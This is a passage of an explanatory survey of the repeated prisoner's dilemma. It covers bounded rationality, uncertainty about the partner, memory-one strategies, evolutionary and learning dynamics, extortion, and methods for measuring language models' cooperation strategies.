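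This preference can undermine cooperation, even though cooperating is simple. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, explains that two GRIM players are not in equilibrium under it. Neither ever defects, so neither uses its second state. Either could switch to a one-state machine that always cooperates and earn just as much. The other could then defect without retaliation. The same reasoning rules out an equilibrium between any two machines that cooperate in all rounds.

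Cooperation can survive if the players use their punishments during normal play. Take payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and let both players use win-stay lose-shift but open with a defection. Each earns 1 point in the first round, switches, and cooperates from then on. Now neither can give up a state. A one-state machine that always cooperates would earn 0 in every round, because the partner would keep the move that was earning it 4. A machine that always defects would alternate between 1 and 4, which averages 2.5 instead of 3. (With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always defecting would average 3, so the players would need a longer opening punishment.)

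Small changes to the assumptions alter this conclusion. Chen proposes that a player simplifies its machine only if the result is still a Nash equilibrium. GRIM then survives, because a player keeps the unused state if it can see that its partner would exploit an unconditional cooperator. Hernández and Solan (2018), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, subtract a small amount from a player's score for each state in its machine and let players choose machines at random. As this deduction shrinks towards zero, the equilibria come close to any reachable pair of averages above 1 point each, much as in the folk theorem. In these equilibria, the players first punish each other, then go through a long agreed sequence of moves, and finally settle into the intended pattern, reusing states from the long sequence. Neither player knows which states the other is reusing, so neither can safely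 build a smaller machine to exploit the other.

In a match of known length, deducting points for each state in a player's machine has two opposite effects on cooperation. Against GRIM in ten rounds, the ten-state machine that defects at the end earns 2 points more than GRIM does but uses eight more states, so a deduction above 0.25 points a state outweighs the gain from counting rounds. But any deduction also gives a player reason to drop GRIM's second state, which is unused while both players cooperate but provides the threat that keeps the partner cooperating.

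### Players who ignore small gains

In a 1980 paper on collusion between firms with long but finite lives, the economist Roy Radner instead used an epsilon-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing only its own. Suppose two GRIM players meet for 100 rounds. The best either can do is defect in the last round, which raises its total from 300 points to 302, or by 0.02 points a round. A player that ignores gains that small will keep cooperating.

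Nash had made much the same point about GRIM in 1950. The total gain is 2 points regardless of match length, so the gain per round is 0.2 in a ten-round match and 0.002 in a 1,000-round match. Cooperation should therefore be easier to sustain in longer matches.

One weakness of this explanation is that it works only if players measure the gain against the whole match. A player who reaches round 100 and considers only what is left chooses between 3 points and 5, so the 2-point difference is no longer small.

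Epsilon-equilibrium also permits too many outcomes to predict when cooperation will end. A threshold strategy cooperates for a fixed number of rounds as long as the other player does, and then defects until the end. As Lindgren and Verendel point out, a player can always do better by switching to defection one round before its partner, which is backward induction in another form. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that switch gains exactly 2 points whether the partner's threshold is round 99 or round 10. A tolerance of 0.02 points a round therefore makes two players with the same threshold an epsilon-equilibrium wherever the threshold lies. Two players who always defect are an equilibrium as well.

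### Players who are unsure about each other

The players in the last explanation have perfect memories, calculate without effort and pursue every gain. Their only limitation is that they are uncertain about their partner. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), one player, whom we will call Ben, believes there is a small chance, p, that the other, Ann, can play only tit-for-tat.

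Suppose that p is 0.1 and 50 rounds remain. Ben could cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for the rest of the match. If Ann is a tit-for-tat player, he earns 150 points. If she is rational, the worst case for Ben is that she defects at once, and he earns 0 points in that round and 1 in each of the other 49. His expected total is at least 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 49 = 59.1 points, compared with 50 from mutual defection. At p = 0.1, this plan beats mutual defection whenever five or more rounds remain, so even a small chance that Ann reciprocates can make cooperation worth trying.

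A rational Ann can work this out too. If she defects while Ben is cooperating, she reveals that she is rational, since a tit-for-tat player would never do that. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the match, and she earns 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards. If she imitates tit-for-tat, Ben learns nothing about her and still has reason to cooperate. She therefore does best to keep imitating it until near the end, and he cooperates even though he thinks she is probably imitating.

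Kreps and colleagues use this argument to limit how long the final stretch of defection can be. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1 and mutual defection 0. When only one player defects, the defector earns a and the cooperator earns b. In any equilibrium that the players could not both improve on, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2p)/p rounds remain. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give a = 2 and b = −1/2, so the limit is 3 + 6/p rounds.

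At p = 0.1, all the defection falls within the last 63 rounds, whether the match lasts 100 rounds or 10,000. At p = 0.01, it falls within the last 603. Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are loose. Even at p = 1, the formula allows nine rounds of defection, although a player certain to face tit-for-tat would defect only in the last round.

Cooperation can be rational even if Ben knows that Ann is rational, provided Ann is not sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because pretending benefits him too. Kreps and colleagues show that one can add further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows. Cooperation until near the end stays rational as long as Ann's rationality is not common knowledge. It would be common knowledge if both players knew it, both knew that both knew it, and so on.

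A chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player guarantees cooperation in a long enough match. In a second model, each player instead thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as players do in a stag hunt. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one possible equilibrium, but others involve much less cooperation. If only one player is unsure about the other in this way, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout.

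Players may also be unsure about the length of the match. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. An experimenter who wants to test backward induction should therefore tell each player how many rounds there are and that the other player has been told the same.

### How people play when they know the end

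In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and concluded that it appeared to predict people's behaviour well.

The broadest evidence comes from Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, who reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one. Contrary to backward induction, the rules of the match markedly affected how much people cooperated at the start. As people gained experience, many adopted threshold strategies, and the first defection slowly moved to earlier rounds, the direction that backward induction predicts.

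In a 2017 study, Mao and colleagues followed this process for much longer, with 94 people playing up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stabilized. Around 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating until their partner defected, even though they earned fewer points by doing so. Mao and colleagues concluded that such a minority could sustain cooperation indefinitely.

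A strict limit on memory does not explain these results. People can count to ten, and two GRIM players with nine states would cooperate in the last round, but experienced people seldom do. A willingness to forgo small gains would allow the pattern but does not explain why the first defection moves earlier and then stops moving.

Doubt about the partner can explain both. People who start with too high an estimate of p will lower it as partners defect on them, so they should defect earlier. If a large share of the population reciprocates, the estimate need not fall to zero, and the shift toward earlier defection should stop before cooperation disappears. But the fit is only qualitative. With p = 0.4, the formula of Kreps and colleagues allows defection in the last 18 rounds, so it rules out no pattern of play in a ten-round match.

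In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict what the other player would do, both in matches with a known end and in matches that could end by chance. The predictions were accurate on the whole, and players expected behaviour to change differently over the two kinds of match. Their beliefs about others' strategies also varied a good deal from person to person, so players are evidently not all certain that they face a perfect reasoner.

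### How much depends on the limit assumed

A critic can object that a theorist who can choose the limit can obtain almost any result. Lindgren and Verendel give a simple example in which players have only three plans for a ten-round match: defect from the start, cooperate for five rounds, or cooperate for all ten. Under the last two plans, a player stops cooperating early if the other defects. Each plan is an equilibrium when both players use it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who cooperate for all ten rounds earn 30 each, and one who switched to the five-round plan would earn 24. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only because the plans in between are excluded. If they were allowed, a player could earn 32 by stopping after nine rounds.

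The work on complexity has the same difficulty. A pair of GRIM players passes one test of simplicity and fails another, and both tests seem reasonable. Theorists can't settle the matter with a general measure of complexity either. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) studies a game between an automaton and a perceptron, a very simple artificial neural network that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Each can carry out some strategies that the other cannot, so neither is the more limited player overall. Neyman says that each way of representing limited players has pros and cons, and does not claim that automata are the best.

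Each theorem still holds under its own assumptions, but this objection means that cooperation alone is weak evidence for any particular limit. To explain cooperation with one of these theories, a researcher needs independent evidence of the limit. Such evidence is hard to get for people but easier to get for language models, because the experimenter directly controls several of the possible limits.

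### Which limits a language model has

A language-model agent that receives the full history and the round number can read "round 10 of 10" in its prompt instead of using ten states to count the rounds. It can also reread the history before each move, so its prompt differs for each of the 1,023 sequences of moves that the other player could have made in a ten-round match, more than the 512 states that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's result needs. If a model could use everything it can read, limited memory would give it no reason to cooperate.

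The model may not use all the text in its prompt or draw the right conclusion from it. It could overlook the round number, or miscount the rounds when the number is not given. These would be limits on computation, which the number of states does not measure well. Backward induction need not require much computation, because the general argument takes only a few sentences and a model that has learned it can apply it to a match of any length.

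The automata results also assume that a machine always makes the same move in a given state. A language model that samples its replies does not fit this assumption. Neyman described the corresponding question as open for machines that randomise in matches of known length.

Shortening the history creates real bounded recall. A model that sees only the last five rounds and no round number cannot plan to defect only in round 10, for the same reason as any other player with a five-round memory. Adding the round number makes that plan possible again, even if the prompt still leaves out the earlier rounds. Two studies that describe their agents as having a five-round memory may therefore be testing different limits.

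Penalties for complexity usually don't apply during a match, because a model loses no points for reasoning at length unless the rules deduct them. They could matter earlier, when someone designs or trains the agent. Hernández and Solan consider this kind of case, comparing their players to employers who pay to train staff for later negotiations. The employer may be able to calculate without limit, but the employee can only follow the training.

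Doubt about the partner arises in almost every experiment, because the prompt rarely describes how the other player chooses its moves. A more capable model would have the same doubt, since it comes from the situation. In a ten-round game, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is the best reply to either GRIM or tit-for-tat. A model that reasons perfectly well can play this way because it expects its partner to reciprocate, so the pattern need not be a failure of backward induction.

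An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time.

| Possible reason for cooperating | Change to make | Expected result if the reason is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot tell which round it is in | Add the round number | Defection appears in the last round |
| Complex strategies are costly | Deduct points for long replies | The model uses simpler rules, some of which may not punish |
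| The model ignores small gains | Multiply all payoffs by ten | More defection near the end, if the model ignores gains below a fixed number of points |
| The model thinks the partner may reciprocate | State the chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat, and vary it | The first defection comes earlier as the chance falls |
| The model doubts that the partner knows the length | State that both players have the same information | The first defection comes earlier |

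The third test works because multiplying the payoffs does not change the choices of a player who pursues every gain. The fourth should include a condition in which the chance is zero and the partner is rational and knows the same facts. A model that cooperates in the last round of that condition gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 point if the partner defects, so doubt about the partner cannot explain the choice.

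## Predicting play when agents learn, imitate or are selected

The limited players of the previous section still compared their strategies and picked the best. Many agents instead copy someone who is doing well, repeat what earned points before, or use an inherited strategy that spread because earlier copies of it earned enough. Szabó and Fáth point out that definitions of perfect rationality mostly rule choices out, whereas a theory of players like these has to state what they do: how much of the past they use, which alternatives they try and when they switch. Predicting play then requires calculating how many points each strategy earns against each of the others, and how those earnings change the mix of strategies in use.

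### Strategies as five numbers

A memory-one strategy bases each move only on the previous round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table, the player's own move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the other defected.

| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
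|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The letter g stands for generosity, the chance of letting a defection pass. A memory-one player cannot tell one defection from three in a row. Theorists have mostly studied memory-one strategies anyway, partly because describing a strategy that looks back two rounds takes 21 numbers instead of five, and partly because people mostly play simple strategies, as Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) note in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*. The five numbers are easy to measure in a language model by presenting each of the five situations to it many times, as the next section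 describes.

Suppose Ann and Ben both use memory-one strategies. Each round has one of four outcomes, and the probabilities for the next round depend only on the present outcome, so the match is a Markov chain. If Ann has just cooperated and Ben has just defected, the outcome is CD for her and DC for him. Both will cooperate in the next round with probability p(CD) × q(DC), where p and q are Ann's and Ben's probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Only Ann will cooperate with probability p(CD) × (1 − q(DC)), and so on. These four probabilities form one row of a table, M, which has a row for each present outcome and is all we need to follow the match from a given starting outcome.

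*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) gives Ann's average payoff per round as (1 − δ) v (I − δM)⁻¹ g₁. Here v is the row of probabilities for the four first-round outcomes, g₁ lists Ann's points for each outcome, and I is the identity matrix. The formula adds up her expected points in every round, each weighted by the chance that the match lasts that long.

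In an endless match without mistakes, the opening moves can affect every later round. Pal and colleagues consider two players who copy each other's last move, as in tit-for-tat, but one opens with cooperation 40 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Both cooperate in the first round in 24 per cent of matches and both defect in another 24 per cent, and they repeat that outcome in every later round. In the other 52 per cent, they take turns exploiting each other. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.52 × 2.5 = 2.26 points per round.

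### When players make mistakes

Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move with a small probability. Two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating, but after one mistake they take turns exploiting each other. The next mistake leads with equal probability to mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and a mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes, so each player averages (3 + 5 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points per round. This average is the same for any error rate above zero and below one, and rarer mistakes only make each phase last longer.

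Win-stay lose-shift players recover quickly from a mistake. Suppose Ann defects by mistake while Ben cooperates. Ann earns 5, so she defects again, and Ben earns 0, so he switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation. Over these two rounds, Ann earns 6 points, the same as if both had cooperated, and Ben earns 1.

The method of Baek and colleagues gives the long-run averages for every pair in the table, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and errors in one move out of a hundred.

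| Both players use | Average per round | What follows a single mistake during cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | Cooperation in the next round |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | A few retaliations, until one player forgives |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | One round of mutual defection |
| Forgiver | 2.74 | Alternating exploitation until another mistake, which restores cooperation |
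| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | Alternating exploitation until another mistake, which may lead to mutual defection |
| GRIM | 1.04 | Mutual defection until both players cooperate by mistake in the same round |
| Always defect | 1.03 | (These players do not cooperate) |

All of these pairs except the last earn exactly 3 points when nobody makes a mistake, so error-free matches between cooperative players do not distinguish the strategies. Forgiver's middling score also depends on the players moving at the same time. Zagorsky and colleagues found in 2013 that it prevails when players take turns.

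Waiting for mistakes is an inefficient way to observe these differences. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a ten-round match between two players has only an 18 per cent chance of containing any mistake. An experimenter can instead deliberately change one move, for example in round 4, and watch the following rounds. The history shown to both players must then include the changed move rather than the original. The experimenter must also decide whether to warn the players that moves can go wrong, since a warning gives them a reason to be more forgiving.

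### How much to forgive

Forgiveness can restore cooperation after a mistake, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. To find the limit, suppose that an endless match has reached steady cooperation and that Ben uses generous tit-for-tat, forgiving a defection with probability g. If Ann defects once and then returns to cooperation, she gains T − R = 2 points now. In the next round Ben defects with probability 1 − g, and if he does, she loses R − S = 3 points. Ann doesn't benefit from defecting if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3.

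She could also defect for good. Ben would then cooperate in a fraction g of the rounds, and she would average 5g + 1 × (1 − g) = 1 + 4g points. This is no better than 3 if g is at most 1/2. Both conditions have to hold, so the greatest safe generosity is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

In a donation game the two conditions coincide at 1 − c/b, the value that Baek and colleagues use. The limit is lower if the match may end, because the retaliation may never come. The first condition becomes g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ), which allows a generosity of about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and none at δ = 2/3, the threshold at which tit-for-tat itself becomes an equilibrium. A model that forgives a third of defections is therefore slightly too generous at δ = 0.9, although its partner must discover this to exploit it.

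### Strategies that spread

Replicator dynamics is the simplest model of selection. If x is the share of a large population that uses a strategy, its rate of change is

x × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

Biologists interpret payoffs as numbers of offspring. The same equation can describe people who copy successful people, and it could also describe a market in which companies deploy more copies of the software agents that earn the most.

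At δ = 0.75, as worked out earlier, GRIM earns 12 points against itself and 3 against always defecting, while always defecting earns 8 against GRIM and 4 against itself. If a share x of the population uses GRIM and the rest always defect, GRIM earns 3 + 9x on average and always defecting earns 4 + 4x. The rate of change of x is therefore x(1 − x)(5x − 1), so GRIM spreads if more than a fifth of the population uses it and dies out if less than a fifth does. A rational player needed the same one-in-five confidence that the other player would use GRIM before choosing it, but here the outcome depends on the starting share rather than on anyone's beliefs.

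Any stable resting point of such dynamics is a Nash equilibrium, as Szabó and Fáth explain, but a population may never settle. A population playing tit-for-tat is likely to keep changing if players make mistakes. At an error rate of 1 per cent, tit-for-tat players earn 2.25 points against each other, while a player who always cooperates earns 2.96 against them. Unconditional cooperation therefore spreads until it has almost replaced tit-for-tat. A defector then earns 4.94 points against the cooperators, so defection takes over. Baek and colleagues found this cycle, from defection through tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back, in simulated populations of 100 players with deterministic strategies that could depend only on the other player's last move.

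Allowing probabilities between 0 and 1 changes the result. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of players who cooperated with various probabilities depending on the other player's last move. Defectors usually took over. But when the starting mix included a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, defectors spread at first, then declined as they ran out of players to exploit, and the strategy close to tit-for-tat took over. Generous tit-for-tat, which cooperated after about one third of the other player's defections, then replaced it.

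Nowak and Sigmund then added mutation and let players respond to their own last move as well as their opponent's. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), they reported that win-stay lose-shift was unexpectedly successful. The strategy repairs mistakes, and it also stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making the population vulnerable to defectors. If a player using it accidentally defects on an unconditional cooperator, that player earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another mistake. Unconditional cooperators therefore average about 1.5 points in a population of win-stay lose-shift players, who earn 2.95 from each other.

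Axelrod's payoffs are a borderline case for win-stay lose-shift, because a constant defector alternates between 5 points and 1 against it and so averages exactly R. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the defector earns 2.985 points and win-stay lose-shift earns 2.951 against itself, so a defector can invade the pure strategy. If the win-stay lose-shift players cooperate after mutual defection only 90 per cent of the time, they earn 2.94 and the defector earns 2.88, which prevents the invasion. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the pure strategy resists invasion without this change, because the defector averages only 2.5. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about win-stay lose-shift only because one set T at 5 and the other at 4.

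Real populations are finite, so chance also affects which strategies spread. Baek and colleagues model this with a Moran process, in which one randomly chosen player dies at each step and another, chosen with probability proportional to its success, leaves a copy in its place. A mutant exactly as successful as the others still takes over a population of N players with probability 1/N. Baek and colleagues found that when cooperating required only a small sacrifice, randomised responses helped players who looked only at the other's last move, because they made generous tit-for-tat possible. Players who also remembered their own move did best with plain win-stay lose-shift, and randomising could increase their cooperation only when cooperating required a large sacrifice.

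These results are predictions about long processes with a particular supply of mutants. If an experimenter runs selection for only a few generations on five or ten strategies, the outcome depends mostly on the starting mix, as the one-in-five threshold for GRIM illustrates.

### Partners, rivals and extortion

In 2018, Christian Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak sorted strategies by their aims. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself and is a Nash equilibrium, so no opponent can earn more than R per round against it. A rival strategy, such as always defecting, never earns less than its opponent. According to *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020), most well-known strategies act as one or the other, and tit-for-tat can be both if nobody makes mistakes. In a match that may end, however, tit-for-tat can finish having been exploited once more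 than its opponent, so it is no longer strictly a rival.

Whether a strategy is a partner depends on the payoffs and on δ. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay lose-shift and Forgiver are partners in an endless match but not for any δ below 1, because a defector gets the 5 before the 1 and later payoffs count for less. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that partner strategies exist for every repeated prisoner's dilemma and every memory length.

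In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson published their zero-determinant strategies, which are memory-one strategies that force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy of this kind makes its user's surplus over P a chosen multiple of the other player's. The table shows how Ann can make her surplus three times Ben's with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

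| Last outcome (Ann first) | Chance that Ann cooperates next | Change from her last move | Her surplus minus 3 × his |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is Ann's chance of cooperating next minus her last move, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because her rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. Ann has chosen her probabilities so that each change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. That column must therefore average zero too, so her surplus is three times his.

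If Ben only wants to maximise his own score, he should always cooperate. He then earns 1.91 points a round and Ann earns 3.73. Refusing would lower his score as well as hers. Extortion therefore works against a partner who adapts while the extortioner's strategy stays fixed. An extortioner is a useful opponent in an experiment because it helps distinguish players who maximise points from those who give up points to avoid unequal treatment.

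Under selection, extortioners do badly because they meet each other. If each player's surplus above 1 point must be three times the other's, both earn exactly 1. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat in an endless match. Against win-stay lose-shift it earns 2.36 and its opponent earns 1.45, but win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 from one another, so in a population of them the extortioner outscores each opponent but earns less overall. The Scientist's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* (2013) described a *Nature Communications* study that followed the downfall of such a selfish strategy in an evolving population. Generous zero-determinant strategies last longer. They accept a larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation and earn 3 points each when they meet.

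### Players who learn from their rewards

Selection changes how many agents use a strategy, while reinforcement learning changes a single agent's strategy by making actions more likely if they have led to high rewards. An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment and does not model the partner's learning.

Independent learners tend to drift towards defection. If Ben cooperates with probability q regardless of what Ann does, she earns 3q from cooperating and 1 + 4q from defecting, so defection is better by 1 + q points at every q. Early in training, Ben chooses moves more or less at random, so to Ann he does seem to ignore what she does. She learns to defect, he learns the same from her, and cooperation has disappeared by the time either could respond to it.

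Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can escape this trap because it takes the future into account. It keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. For a player with one round of memory, that makes eight estimates. After each move, it updates one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (points received + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.15, defecting on a cooperator raises the estimate for defecting to 0.75, while mutual cooperation raises the estimate for cooperating to only 0.45. Defecting also lowers later payoffs, but the table reflects this only once the agent has learned that the situation that follows has a low value.

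Even against a fixed tit-for-tat partner, steady cooperation is worth only slightly more than defecting once when δ = 0.9. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. A learner has to detect a difference of 0.7 points in 30, which random variation can easily hide when the partner is also learning and experimenting.

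Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, studied when pairs of Q-learners learn to cooperate. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R (32, 40 or 48), δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95) and memory (one, two or three rounds). They ran training 1,000 times for each of the 36 combinations, using their main learning settings. The learners chose at random at first, then did so less and less often. Training stopped only when neither learner's strategy had changed for a billion rounds.

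Cooperation generally rose with R and δ, as it does among people, but its average over the three memory lengths never exceeded 60 per cent. With δ = 0.5, there was no cooperation at R = 32, where GRIM is not an equilibrium, and virtually none at R = 40, even though GRIM is an equilibrium there. Cooperation became more common where it was risk-dominant. Longer memory had no consistent effect, and most learned strategies used only one round of memory.

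The learners and people reached cooperation by different strategies. GRIM, common among people, never accounted for more than 0.1 per cent of the learners' strategies. With one round of memory, the learners mostly settled on one of four strategies: always defecting, tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, or cooperating only after mutual defection. Two players who use the last of these alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At R = 48 they average 36.5 points, well short of the 48 they would get by always cooperating, and either could gain by defecting every time. Kasberger and colleagues attribute this strategy to an accident of training. When two learners keep defecting, their estimates of the value of defecting can fall until cooperation looks better. If both switch at about the same time, both receive R, which reinforces the switch. The strategy was so common at R = 48 that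 raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 reduced cooperation.

In some of the same games, people cooperated much more than the algorithms did. For example, at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated in about 60 per cent of rounds and the algorithms in almost none. But when the algorithms explored much more during training, they cooperated 2 to 14 percentage points more than people at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48, where cooperation was easiest to sustain. Whether reinforcement learners defect therefore depends on the payoffs, δ and the amount of exploration. These results don't carry over to language models, since gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which Kasberger and colleagues also ran in 2024, cooperated at a similarly high rate whatever R and δ were.

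### Learners that take the partner's learning into account

An independent learner overlooks one benefit of reciprocity, its effect on what the partner learns. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other 2. Suppose Ann's chance of cooperating is higher by r after Ben cooperates than after he defects. Each time Ben cooperates, he loses 1 point and can expect an extra 2r points from her in the next round of a long match. He therefore learns to defect if r is 0.4 and to cooperate if r is 0.6. Ann would gain a great deal by raising r from 0.4 to 0.6, but only after Ben changes his strategy, so a calculation that holds his strategy fixed omits this gain.

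Jakob Foerster and colleagues built this effect into a learning rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). An independent learner adjusts its settings, θ₁, in the direction that most increases its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) at the partner's present settings, θ₂. Their learner instead uses V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the learner can choose its strategy partly to influence what the partner learns. Two such learners arrived at tit-for-tat and cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas independent learners ended up defecting.

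In its basic form, this method requires the learner to have access to the partner's internal settings and to know how the partner learns. The learner may also use its influence to exploit the partner. If Ann can predict how Ben adapts, she can steer him towards cooperating on unequal terms, as an extortioner does.

Reputation makes the problem harder, because the person who repays a kindness may not be the one who received it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies a donation game in which the giver chooses how much to give, the recipient then rates the giver, and later partners see the rating. One gift can therefore affect the giver's rating, a later partner's generosity, that partner's own rating, and so on through the group before anything returns to the giver. Standard learning methods work only from the eventual rewards and have to estimate which of many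 earlier actions produced them.

Lin and colleagues' learner watches the others' public behaviour and fits a small model of how each one gives and rates. It links these models into a simulation of the whole group and directly calculates how a slight change in its own giving or rating would alter its later rewards. It uses this gradient to decide which way to adjust. The learner receives no bonus for cooperating.

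In the most demanding test, the learner chose both its gifts and its ratings. Its group included one constant defector and one conditional cooperator, which gave more when its own and its partner's reputations were high. With the new method, the learner reached 99 per cent of the benchmark payoff for full cooperation. With four standard methods, including one that adjusts rewards by reputation, it settled on the same response to everyone. When each pair met only once in each role, so that nobody could repay a partner directly, the new method's result fell to 79 per cent. The learner still adapted its gifts to its partners' reputations, but gave everyone the same rating.

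High rewards in these tests don't show that the learner is disposed to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma version, it also exploited partners in good standing to collect T = 5. Every test had a single learner adapting to a population whose rules stayed fixed, so the results show that it can find a good reply to an existing reputation system, which is easier than creating one. Lin and colleagues cite 2021 work by Anastassacos and colleagues in which Q-learners with public reputations had to build cooperation themselves. The learners succeeded only when the experimenters added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

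## Running a language model and reading off its strategy

Models with the same cooperation rate can have different strategies. In a January 2026 study, Pal and colleagues paired five language models for matches of "at least 10 rounds", and all five cooperated in every round of every match. But when the researchers described each possible situation to a model and asked for its next move, the models' strategies differed. After a round of mutual defection, for example, one model always returned to cooperation and another never did, but no match had reached that point.

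The five models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google DeepMind, GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. All five now have successors, so the results below illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

### Preparing the prompt

The prompt in this study labels the two actions L and R and refers to the other player as "another agent". It includes the points for each combination of actions (5, 3, 1 and 0), the rule that the final reward is the total over all rounds, and both players' moves and points from the previous round. The model is asked to reply with a single letter and no explanation.

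Even with neutral labels, a model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its four payoffs. In this study L always meant cooperation and came first, so a model that favoured the first option would have looked cooperative. Swapping the labels in half the runs would rule this out.

The next step is to check that the model understands the prompt. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, did this by asking questions with known answers about the rules (such as the lowest payoff in a single round), the history (such as a player's move in round 5) and the current totals. They repeated the questions in every round of three 100-round matches against a random opponent. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered most types of question correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. The final prompt stated the totals because Llama 2 had done much worse on them with an earlier prompt that made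 it add up the history itself.

Such questions detect misreading but not poor planning. A model can state every payoff correctly and still overlook that a partner will retaliate. An experimenter could also ask how many points three consecutive defections would earn against a player who cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. The answer is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

### How much history to show

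Showing the model only the previous round is enough to measure a memory-one strategy, which consists of the five probabilities of cooperating defined earlier. Showing it more rounds does not always help. Pal and colleagues describe a result from the 2024 study, where Llama 2 could see the whole history of a 100-round match against an opponent that always defected. After round 50 it began to cooperate unconditionally, although the best reply was to always defect.

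Fontana and colleagues decided how many recent rounds to show the model by testing it against an opponent that always defects. They compared windows of different lengths, including ten rounds, with the full history. This opponent is a good choice because the right response, defection, is known. But an experimenter who adjusts the prompt until the model defects has partly determined the result, so the main conclusions should rest on matches against other opponents.

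### Sampling and repetition

Pal and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for every model except GPT-5, which they ran at high reasoning effort. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token at each step, so 50 identical prompts should produce 50 identical replies. Usually they did, but Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 replies after its partner had exploited it. When two tokens are almost equally likely, tiny numerical differences between runs can change which one the software takes.

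These counts are therefore not the probabilities that the model assigns to the two moves. A model that gives L a probability of 0.6 would answer L almost every time at temperature 0, but only about 30 times in 50 at temperature 1. An experiment meant to predict how an agent will behave in deployment should use the agent's actual settings.

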